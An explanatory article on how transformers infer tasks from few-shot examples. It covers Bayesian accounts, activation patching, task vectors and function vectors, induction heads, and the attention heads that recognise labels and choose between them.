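# How transformers infer a task from examples, and the task vectors that text and images share

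## In-context learning and the problem of inferring a task

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to carry out a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers set during training). In ordinary machine learning, a programmer who wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative collects labelled reviews and adjusts a model's weights until its outputs match the labels. With in-context learning, the programmer puts a few labelled reviews in the prompt before a new one and takes the model's next words as its label. The models that do this are mostly transformers, the neural-network design behind today's large language models.

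A very short prompt of this kind might look like this:

```
Greece -> Athens
Peru -> Lima
Australia ->
```

Each solved pair is an example (many papers say "demonstration"), and a prompt with two of them is "two-shot". The last input, Australia, is the query. The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer from the two pairs which mapping from inputs to outputs the writer wants, a step known as task inference, and then apply that mapping to Australia. Athens and Lima are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries, so the answer could be Canberra or Sydney. Most people would answer Canberra, relying on a prior sense of what people usually ask.

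A handful of examples is usually enough to infer a task. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) showed people five examples of each of 24 small tasks, such as making a word plural or picking the larger of two animals. On all but one task, at least four out of five people described the task correctly. Models of the time could reach 80% accuracy or more on most of the tasks from five examples, but they were much worse at putting the rule into words. The original GPT-3's written instructions scored 6.5 out of 100 when another model was given them to follow, compared with 66.4 for instructions that people wrote. So a model may be able to perform a task that it cannot describe, which is one reason to look for the inferred task inside the model instead of asking the model to state it.

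### What happens to a prompt inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which describes a tool for showing beginners the inside of a language model. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector that it holds for one token after a given layer is a hidden state. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

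$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_{k} a_{i,k}^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_{i,k}^l$ is the output of the layer's $k$-th attention head, and $m_i^l$ is the output of a small network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that handles each token separately. Each layer adds to the previous hidden state, so a researcher can ask what any one head contributed.

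Attention heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at this position, the key describes what kind of information this position holds, and the value is the content that the head can carry elsewhere. (This query is unrelated to the query at the end of a prompt.) The head compares the query at one position with the keys at the available positions, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. At the final arrow in the prompt above, a head might put most of its weight on "Athens" and "Lima" and bring over any information their hidden states hold about the kind of answer wanted.

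These language models read from left to right, so each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at "Athens" therefore can't contain anything about Peru. The last arrow comes after everything else, so the model has access there to both examples and the whole query. The model also predicts the answer from that position, by multiplying the arrow's final hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix that produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Whatever the model has inferred about the task must affect that hidden state, directly or through attention to earlier positions. An arrow or a colon means little by itself, which may leave room in its hidden state for a summary of what came before. Researchers have found that a hidden state from such a separator is often enough to make a model perform the task without the examples, and they call it a task vector.

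"Task vector" also has another meaning. In the literature on model merging, it is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning (further training on one task) and its weights before. Adding that difference to a model changes it for every prompt. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) distinguish this weight-space sense from the activation-space sense, where the vector is a direction among hidden states. An activation-space vector affects only the runs in which someone inserts it and leaves the weights unchanged.

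### Reading a hidden state, and testing what it does

People can't read a hidden state directly. The easiest way to turn one into words is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Normally the model applies the unembedding matrix only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it earlier, for example after layer 10, and lists the highest-scoring tokens, as if the model had to answer at that point. In GPT-2, these early predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer. The method works less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction is often just the input token in more than half the layers.

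Even when a task can be read clearly from a hidden state, that shows only a correlation. The logit lens, or a small classifier trained on hidden states, might pick out "capital city" at the last arrow even if the later layers don't use that information. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the output changes.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, start with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on the second and replaces one state with its saved counterpart. The remaining layers run as usual. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the patched state carries information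 about the landmark, and the later layers use it. The grammar and the question are the same in both prompts, so they cannot explain the shift. Reading a state can give a different result from testing it by patching. Lincroft and colleagues patched the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum, and the answer changed from Rome to Paris. The logit lens, applied to the same state, ranked "France" first and "Paris" third.

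Injection is a variant in which the researcher adds a vector to the existing hidden state rather than replacing it. The researcher often multiplies the vector by a chosen strength first, and the result can depend on that choice.

Patching a state from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient for that behaviour, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy circuit in which either of two components can produce the output. Restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one has no effect. The standard task-vector experiment takes a state from a prompt with examples and places it in a prompt without them. Success shows that one vector is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the model relies on that vector when the examples are present,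 since other routes could produce the same behaviour in parallel. Failure is also hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the patched state may be incompatible with its new context, or that the behaviour may depend on something more spread out than a single vector.

### Models that take images as well as text

A vision-language model takes images and text in one sequence and writes text. The common design has an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder divides a picture into patches and produces vectors that describe them. The connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes them alongside the words, in the same layers and with the same attention heads. A photograph can therefore replace "Greece" in the prompt above, followed by the same separator and the same answer.

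*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) studies three vision-language models that differ in when they combine images and text. LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 are late-fusion models, whose developers trained a connection between an existing image encoder and an existing language model. Mantis-Fuyu comes from the early-fusion family, in which one transformer learns from images and text together from scratch, and its "encoder" is only a linear projection of the raw image patches. The difference matters for any claim that images and text share a task representation. A late-fusion model, unlike an early-fusion one, starts with a language model that could already infer tasks from text, so it may simply map images onto representations learned from text.

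### Task inference as Bayesian updating

None of this explains how a model gets from examples to a task. One influential answer comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. Documents hang together. In a short biography, a nationality tends to follow a name, and an occupation tends to follow the nationality, so a model that identifies the kind of document early will predict the rest better. Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind a latent concept. A prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", resembles no ordinary document. But if the model infers the biography concept from it anyway, "Polish" follows. As a formula:

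$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

The model's prediction is an average of what it would predict under each concept, weighted by how probable the concept is in light of the prompt. With a short list of candidate tasks $\tau$, and examples that are independent once the task is fixed, Bayes' rule gives the weights:

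$$p(\tau\mid\text{examples})\;\propto\;p(\tau)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\tau)$$

The first factor is the prior, the probability of the task $\tau$ before any examples. Each other factor is a likelihood, the probability of an example's output $y_i$ given its input $x_i$ if $\tau$ is the task.

An example from Honovich and colleagues illustrates the rule. The input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot". The task could be to list the words that contain the letter t or to list the words with three letters, since both give exactly this output. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior is 0.7 for the letter-t task and 0.3 for the three-letter task. If both tasks make the output equally likely, the likelihoods cancel and the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3, so the example doesn't help identify the right task.

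Now add a second example, "My dog ate the carrot", with the output "dog, ate, the". Under the three-letter rule this is the expected answer, with a likelihood of 0.9, say. Under the t rule it would have to be a mistake, with a likelihood of 0.02. Then

$$p(\text{three-letter})=\frac{0.3\times 0.9}{0.3\times 0.9+0.7\times 0.02}=\frac{0.27}{0.284}\approx 0.95$$

One informative example has overturned the prior, and the prediction for a new query changes with it. For "Ten men sat under a tree", the t rule gives "Ten, sat, tree" and the three-letter rule gives "Ten, men, sat". If each rule produces its own answer with probability 0.9 and the other rule's answer with probability 0.02, "Ten, men, sat" has a probability of about 0.28 after the coffee sentence and about 0.86 after the carrot sentence.

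The proof by Xie and colleagues generalises this. After $n$ examples, the evidence for a wrong concept relative to the right one is $\exp(n\,r_n)$, where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. The coffee sentence's log-likelihood ratio is zero, so ten more sentences like it would not change the evidence. The carrot sentence's is $\ln(0.02/0.9)\approx-3.8$. If the average settles below zero, the wrong concept's share shrinks exponentially.

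The theorem needs strong assumptions. The pretraining documents come from hidden Markov models (simple random processes with unobserved states), the model has learned their distribution exactly, and the right task is among the concepts that generated them. The examples must also distinguish that task from the alternatives clearly enough to outweigh the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together. Xie and colleagues trained LSTMs (an older kind of network) and small transformers on artificial data of this sort. Both learned in context, and their accuracy improved when the examples were longer or more numerous.

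It is less clear whether large language models trained on real text update this way. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) decoded approximately Bayesian beliefs from the hidden states of six open models, but *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models on a range of reasoning problems and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave models eight examples of a dog-or-cat classification task with the labels replaced by nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42–67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu objects that a Bayesian learner should treat such labels as uninformative. This objection seems hasty, because a Bayesian learner whose candidate tasks include "answer with one of the words already used as answers" would do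 much the same thing. The result does count against a list of candidates made up only of sensible tasks with sensible labels. It also shows that the Bayesian account can be made to fit many results after the fact with a suitable prior and list of candidates.

### Retrieving a task or learning one

In that theory, the right task is always on the list. Task retrieval means using the examples to pick out a task that the model learned in training. Task learning is harder because the model must learn a mapping from the prompt that was not among its training tasks. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) includes a plausible example in its prompts. Triples of invented words ending in "-om" have the label "quil", and triples ending in "-ak" have the label "zorp". The model must label a new triple using this mapping, which no document on the web can have taught it.

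The early evidence pointed towards retrieval. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. When they replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, performance fell by only 0–5 percentage points for nearly all the models. It fell further with other changes, by 5–16 points when random English words replaced the labels in models that predict the label directly, and by 3–16 points in most of the set-ups tested when the input texts were unrelated to the task. Apparently the examples mainly showed the models what sort of text and answer to expect, and the mapping from text to answer came from the models themselves. The effect of random labels varied, though, and GPT-J's performance fell by nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial phrases.

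Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested the two abilities separately. With random labels, a model can succeed only by recognising a familiar task. In a second condition, they removed all wording that hinted at the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1 assigned afresh for each prompt, so that a model could succeed only by using the pairings of inputs and symbols. Across 16 datasets and three families of models, accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose with model size and the number of examples, while accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well with the symbols as with correct labels.

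Flipped labels put the two abilities in conflict, because a model that retrieves the familiar task will contradict the examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models could follow the flipped labels while small ones mostly ignored them. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight datasets. Its average accuracy was 69.5% with no examples, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. On film reviews it gave the flipped answer about half the time, so it neither kept the old mapping nor adopted the new one. But size is not the only factor, because in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text.

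*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) kept the examples' texts fixed in a set of political classification tasks and changed only their labels. The models' answers shifted accordingly, so the finding of Min and colleagues does not always hold. But a model can follow the labels without inferring a rule. The examples in this study were the training texts most similar to the query, and on the two datasets where they helped most, a plain vote among their labels, without a language model, recovered 74–93% of the improvement.

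Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their result could still be a form of retrieval, because a model that handles arbitrary symbols might be translating them back into a concept it already has, such as reading 0 as "negative". The same applies to the "-om" and "-ak" words, since sorting words by their endings is not a new idea. Nobody can check whether a task is new to a model trained on much of the web, because nobody can list its training tasks. Yan and colleagues avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on tasks they chose, so they know which tasks are new.

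## Extracting a task vector from text examples

A model that has inferred a task from examples, whether by retrieving or learning it, must represent the task somewhere in its hidden states when it answers. In October 2023, two groups independently found ways to extract this representation as a single vector and use it in another prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) copies the hidden state at the last separator. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds up the outputs of a few attention heads. Both methods work on a wide range of simple tasks. Later studies have mostly examined how well the vectors transfer to other kinds of prompt and which heads produce them.

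### Moving a hidden state between prompts

Hendel and colleagues borrow a distinction from learning theory. When someone fits a straight line to data, a later prediction needs only the slope and the intercept, and the data can go in the bin. A nearest-neighbour method keeps the data and searches it again for every new input. In-context learning could work either way, since a transformer has access to the examples in every layer. The hypothesis is that it works like the straight line:

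$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\mathcal{A}(S))$$

Here $T([S,x])$ is the transformer's output for examples $S$ and query $x$. The first part of the computation, $\mathcal{A}$, compresses the examples into a vector $\theta$, and the second part, $f$, applies $\theta$ to the query. Hendel and colleagues propose that the layers up to some layer $L$ form $\theta$ at the last arrow, and the remaining layers use it.

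An ordinary run can't test this, because it mixes the two parts. By layer $L$ the hidden state at the last arrow may already contain something about the query, and the layers after $L$ can still draw on the examples through attention. The test therefore uses two prompts:

1. The researcher writes a few-shot prompt that ends in a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. The model runs on this prompt, and the researcher saves the hidden state at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector $\theta$.
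3. The researcher writes a second prompt with only the real query and an arrow, "Corn →", and runs the model on it. At layer $L$, the saved vector replaces the arrow's hidden state.
4. The remaining layers run as usual. If the answer is "Yellow", the vector has done the work of the examples.

The dummy query keeps information about corn out of the vector, and the second prompt has no examples that the later layers could use. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but that worked poorly. They tried each layer on a development set and chose the best one as $L$. It was at a similar intermediate depth in all the models, regardless of their size.

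They ran the test on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters (three LLaMA models, three Pythia models and GPT-J) and 18 tasks, including translation, verb forms, facts about countries and people, and simple operations on letters. Every answer was a single token. The models scored 10–20% on average without examples, and the patched vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that they reached with examples. For LLaMA 13B, the averages over the 18 tasks work out at about 15% without examples, 79% with the vector and 87% with the examples. Single tasks vary a good deal more:

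| Model and task | No examples | Patched vector | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-J, next letter of the alphabet | 16% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-J, uppercase to lowercase | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 10% | 26% | 76% |

The list task is almost useless as a test of the vector, because LLaMA 30B picks the first item even without examples or a vector. On the next-letter task, LLaMA 30B is more accurate with the vector than with the examples it came from, as are several of the other models. On the tasks at the bottom of the table, the vector recovers only part of the ability. Hendel and colleagues expected that more complex tasks might need more than one vector.

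The vectors depend on the task much more than on the particular prompt. Hendel and colleagues took 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each from a different set of examples and a different dummy query, and the vectors for each task formed a distinct cluster. The logit lens makes some of the vectors readable. For LLaMA 13B, the top words for the French-to-English vector include "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. For Pythia 12B, the logit lens gives mostly single letters and words like "the", even though patching works there too.

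To check whether the model also relies on the vector when examples are present, Hendel and colleagues patched the vector for one task into a prompt whose examples showed another. Without patching, the model gave the past tense 96% of the time when the examples showed past-tense verbs. With the vector for "-ing" forms patched in, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. Patching worked less often for the other two pairs. The model performed the patched-in task 77% of the time when the vector was for capitalising a letter and the examples showed the next letter, and 78% of the time when the vector was for taking a list's first item and the examples showed the last.

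So a patched vector can override the examples, at least for three pairs of tasks. Hendel and colleagues conclude that after layer $L$ the model mainly relies on the vector and largely disregards the examples, but their test doesn't seem to support a conclusion that strong. Each attention head after that layer computes its query from the hidden state, so replacing the state also changes what the head retrieves from the examples. In a normal run the vector and the examples agree, and the later layers may well use both.

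### Building a vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues first tried something similar. They averaged GPT-J's hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts, then injected the average into prompts that contained only a new word. Injecting it at layer 12 made the model produce the antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a cleaner vector, they looked for the components that write the task information into that hidden state. They considered only attention heads, because the information has to move there from the examples' tokens.

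For a task $\tau$, let $P_\tau$ be a set of ten-shot prompts that the model answers correctly, and let $a_k^l(p)$ be the output of head $k$ in layer $l$ at the last token of prompt $p$. The head's mean activation for the task is

$$\bar a_k^{\,l}(\tau)=\frac{1}{|P_\tau|}\sum_{p\in P_\tau} a_k^{l}(p)$$

The prompts have different examples and queries, so averaging over 100 of them should leave mainly what they have in common.

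The next step is to find out which heads matter. Todd and colleagues shuffle the answers among the examples, so that Greece might be paired with Lima. The shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ looks normal but no longer shows the task. They run the model on it, replace the output of a single head with that head's mean activation, and record how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_k^l\mid\tilde p)=P\big(y\mid\tilde p,\;a_k^l:=\bar a_k^{\,l}(\tau)\big)-P\big(y\mid\tilde p\big)$$

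This is the head's causal indirect effect. If the right answer had a probability of 0.10 before the replacement and 0.15 after it, the effect is 0.05. Averaging over all tasks and shuffled prompts gives each head one score, and the top-scoring heads form a set $\mathcal{A}$ (unrelated to the $\mathcal{A}$ of Hendel and colleagues). The function vector is the sum of their mean activations:

$$v_\tau=\sum_{(l,k)\in\mathcal{A}}\bar a_k^{\,l}(\tau)$$

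The set of heads is the same for every task. Only the mean activations change.

In GPT-J, ten heads out of 448 were enough, and adding more improved results little on most tasks. Todd and colleagues used 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. These heads are mainly in the early-middle and middle layers, and on few-shot prompts they attend mostly to the answers in the examples. Each head has only a small effect on its own, and the largest average effect in GPT-J is about 0.053, or five percentage points of probability.

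Todd and colleagues then injected the function vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. They averaged accuracy over six tasks and counted only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so 100% would mean that the vector fully replaces the examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
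|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector works better with shuffled examples than with none, probably because they still show the format and the kind of answer wanted. On another 34 tasks, with no examples in the prompt, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

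A function vector probably triggers a computation that the middle layers carry out. Some older word models instead shift a word's meaning by a fixed amount, turning "king" into "queen" by adding a constant. Todd and colleagues use antonyms to argue that function vectors don't work this way. If adding $v$ to the vector for "big" gave "small", adding $v$ again would have to give "big", so $2v=0$ and $v$ would do nothing. Yet the antonym vector works in both directions. It also has almost no effect in the last layers, where a fixed shift should work as well as anywhere else.

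### Unfamiliar prompts

Todd and colleagues extracted their vectors from prompts in a question-and-answer format ("Q:", "A:") and tested them in 20 other formats. On prompts without examples, the vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, though results varied widely between formats. The vectors also worked in running text. After the words "can be understood as a synonym for", the antonym vector raised the share of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%. In another completion, GPT-J's text gives "divorce" as the dictionary meaning of "marriage".

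With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then kept writing in French. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures more than word-by-word translation. But in these tests they injected the vector again at every new token, which might be enough by itself to keep the text in French.

The 20 formats were also fairly alike, since each gave an input and then an output. To test bigger changes in format, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used four Llama and Qwen models to extract function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals. They used open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, meaning that their directions were almost unrelated.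 In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by format rather than by relation.

Opiełka and colleagues took antonym vectors from three kinds of prompt and injected them into a prompt that ended with the query "salty". The vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts made the beginnings of French antonyms more likely, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Averaging over prompts evidently preserves the format they share as well as the task.

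Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that produce similar outputs for the same relation, whatever the format. Vectors built from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases, but the vectors had very little effect in prompts without examples. In every model, the top 20 heads of each kind had at most four in common. So some heads represent "antonym" across formats, but they are mostly not the ones that make the model produce antonyms.

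### How the two vectors differ

Hendel and colleagues' task vector is a complete hidden state from one prompt. It contains everything the model has accumulated at that arrow by layer $L$, including MLP outputs and any traces of the dummy query. A function vector is the sum of only selected attention heads' outputs, averaged over many prompts. Since those heads are in different layers, the sum need not match any hidden state the model produces.

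Task vectors and function vectors also enter the model differently. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the task vector replaces the hidden state at the chosen layer, while the function vector is added to it. Replacement erases whatever the model had computed at the arrow, so later layers can access the query only by attending to its own tokens.

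Todd and colleagues report that adding the averaged hidden state to the existing state gives only 9.5% accuracy in GPT-J without examples, against 57.5% for the function vector. Hendel and colleagues, however, replaced the existing state. Adding one complete hidden state to another doubles whatever the two have in common, which could easily disturb the later layers. The result supports selecting heads when the vector will be added, but doesn't show that function vectors are better than the vectors of Hendel and colleagues.

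Both methods need labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt, one to choose a layer and the other to choose heads. The averaging is optional, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) computes a function vector from a single prompt to study what each example contributes. The two kinds of vector are built differently but seem to capture much the same thing. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) used both on Qwen3 models and found that the task information became transferable at similar places in the prompt with either kind.

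### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Before 2023, the main proposed mechanism for in-context learning was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes B more likely to come next. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records the preceding token at each position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, not only in literal copying, and in large models as well as tiny ones.

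Induction heads and function-vector heads are easy to confuse on a few-shot prompt. In the capital-city prompt, the tokens after the earlier arrows are "Athens" and "Lima", so an induction head at the last arrow attends to those answers. Function-vector heads mostly do too, but copying either city would give the wrong answer for Australia. Todd and colleagues checked their ten GPT-J heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where only a real induction head should show this attention pattern, and found it in three of them.

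In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random sequences, and a function-vector score, based on its causal indirect effect. Then they compared the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. However, the scores are correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads.

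That correlation makes it hard to isolate the effect of removing one kind of head. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads by replacing their outputs with an average, few-shot accuracy fell. But some of those heads also had high function-vector scores. When they repeated the ablation and spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, accuracy fell about as much as it did when they ablated random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

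Yin and Steinhardt chose the function vector heads for helping with few-shot answers and the induction heads for their attention pattern on random tokens, so the comparison somewhat favors the function vector heads. They did at least select the heads on 26 tasks and test the ablations on 19 others. The unequal selection also can't explain why removing the induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

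Part of the disagreement with the 2022 paper comes from how it measured in-context learning, which was by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. Copying helps a model predict the many names and phrases that recur in a long text, but it helps much less when the answer has to be a new word. Induction heads can be indispensable when the task consists of recurring patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance on artificial token sequences when their induction heads were disabled.

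Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them as their function-vector scores rose, while no head went the other way. They conjecture that learning induction is a step toward learning the more complex function-vector mechanism. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a case that would fit this, in which the examples show addition with every answer one too high. Six heads seem to be necessary for the task, and they work much like induction heads, but they carry pieces of the "+1" operation to the last equals sign instead of a token. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and few-shot accuracy started to rise when the induction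 heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did.

The balance between function-vector heads and induction heads also depends on how a model is built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations on an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and two variants that reuse layers. One variant duplicates layers during training, and the other runs a block of layers twice. In all three models, removing function-vector heads did more to hurt few-shot performance, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the improvement over the course of a long text. On both measures, the variants relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did.

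### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

One result seems to contradict this. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) ablated the top 10% of induction heads in Llama 2 70B on classification tasks with eight examples. Accuracy dropped from 80.57% to 2.50%, while ablating the same number of random heads left it at 79.13%. They did not exclude function-vector heads from the ablation, which may explain some of the drop. But guessing among two or three labels would score far higher than 2.50%, so the model must mostly have stopped answering with the labels.

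The hidden states support the same conclusion. Without the induction heads, a simple classifier could still use the hidden states to separate queries with different labels, but those states no longer lined up with the unembedding vectors of the label words, so the model couldn't express the distinction in the right words.

Three of the same authors took this up in a second paper, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. Following Pan and colleagues, Yang and colleagues there separate task recognition, which they define as identifying the set of possible labels, from task learning, which is picking the right label for the query. They score each head for both. Take film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative". Each label has an unembedding vector, $w_{\text{pos}}$ or $w_{\text{neg}}$, and together the two span a plane. A head's recognition score is the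 length of its output $a$ after projection onto that plane:

$$\mathrm{TR}=\lVert \mathrm{Proj}\,a\rVert$$

The learning score measures how far the output favours the correct label over the wrong one, relative to that length. For a positive review it is

$$\mathrm{TL}=\frac{a\cdot(w_{\text{pos}}-w_{\text{neg}})}{\lVert \mathrm{Proj}\,a\rVert}$$

With two labels, a head that promotes both equally scores high on recognition and zero on learning. With more than two, the numerator is an average over the incorrect labels.

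On average over seven datasets, ablating the top 3% of recognition heads in Llama 3 8B cut the share of answers that were labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the top 3% of learning heads cut that share by only about 10 points, but accuracy dropped by about 30% because the model often chose the wrong label. The attention patterns fit these roles, since recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples and learning heads attend more to the query.

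Induction heads belong mostly with the recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads rank on average within about the top 20% for recognition, but only around the middle for learning. That would explain the collapse to 2.50%. It may also explain why Yin and Steinhardt saw so little harm from removing induction heads, since most of their tasks have no short list of labels to recognise. They also left the function-vector heads in place, and those may do the same job. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction and function-vector scores were correlated but that the two groups shared hardly any heads, though Yang and colleagues cite them as finding a strong overlap.

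Yang and colleagues describe the recognition heads as largely the same across tasks, and the learning heads as more task-specific. But when they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1, ablating the recognition heads did little harm, so those heads may be tied to particular label words.

Whether recognition heads or learning heads make the better task vector depends on the task. For classification without examples, a vector built from recognition heads restored accuracy to roughly the few-shot level, while one built from learning heads helped less. Learning heads gave the better vector when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of answers.

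## How several examples combine, and what ambiguous examples do

Todd and colleagues averaged each function vector over about a hundred prompts, which hides how any single prompt produces one. A real prompt has only a few pairs, and they may not be equally useful. A pair that fits two tasks does little by itself to identify the right one, and several such pairs could lead the model to the wrong task. Two overlapping teams at Saarland University have studied how the pairs combine. The first team worked out which parts of a prompt must exchange information, and the second decomposed a single prompt's function vector.

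### Between the examples, then to the last token

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) cut groups of connections between positions in a prompt and measured how much accuracy remained. They worked mainly with Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. To cut the connection from "Athens" to the last separator, for example, they ran the model on a second prompt made of random words. When the last separator attended to the position of "Athens", they replaced the keys and values there with those from the same position in the second prompt. Every other position could still use the original keys and values.

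They first kept only the connections that a simple account would need. Each example's input could pass information to its own output, and the outputs and the query could pass information to the last separator, but no information could pass between examples. With ten examples, this version scored 93% on the past tense, against 99% for the intact model. It scored only 41% on capital cities, against 88%, and 55% on capitalisation, against 99%. Restoring some of the connections between examples raised the scores to 80% on capital cities and 97% on capitalisation.

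The connections between examples have most of their effect in the lower half of the layers, and the connections to the last separator have most of theirs in the middle and upper layers. So the model seems to work in two steps. First, each example's hidden states take in information from earlier examples, which Bakalova and colleagues call contextualization. Then attention heads gather the results at the last separator, which they call aggregation. Most function-vector heads take part in the second step.

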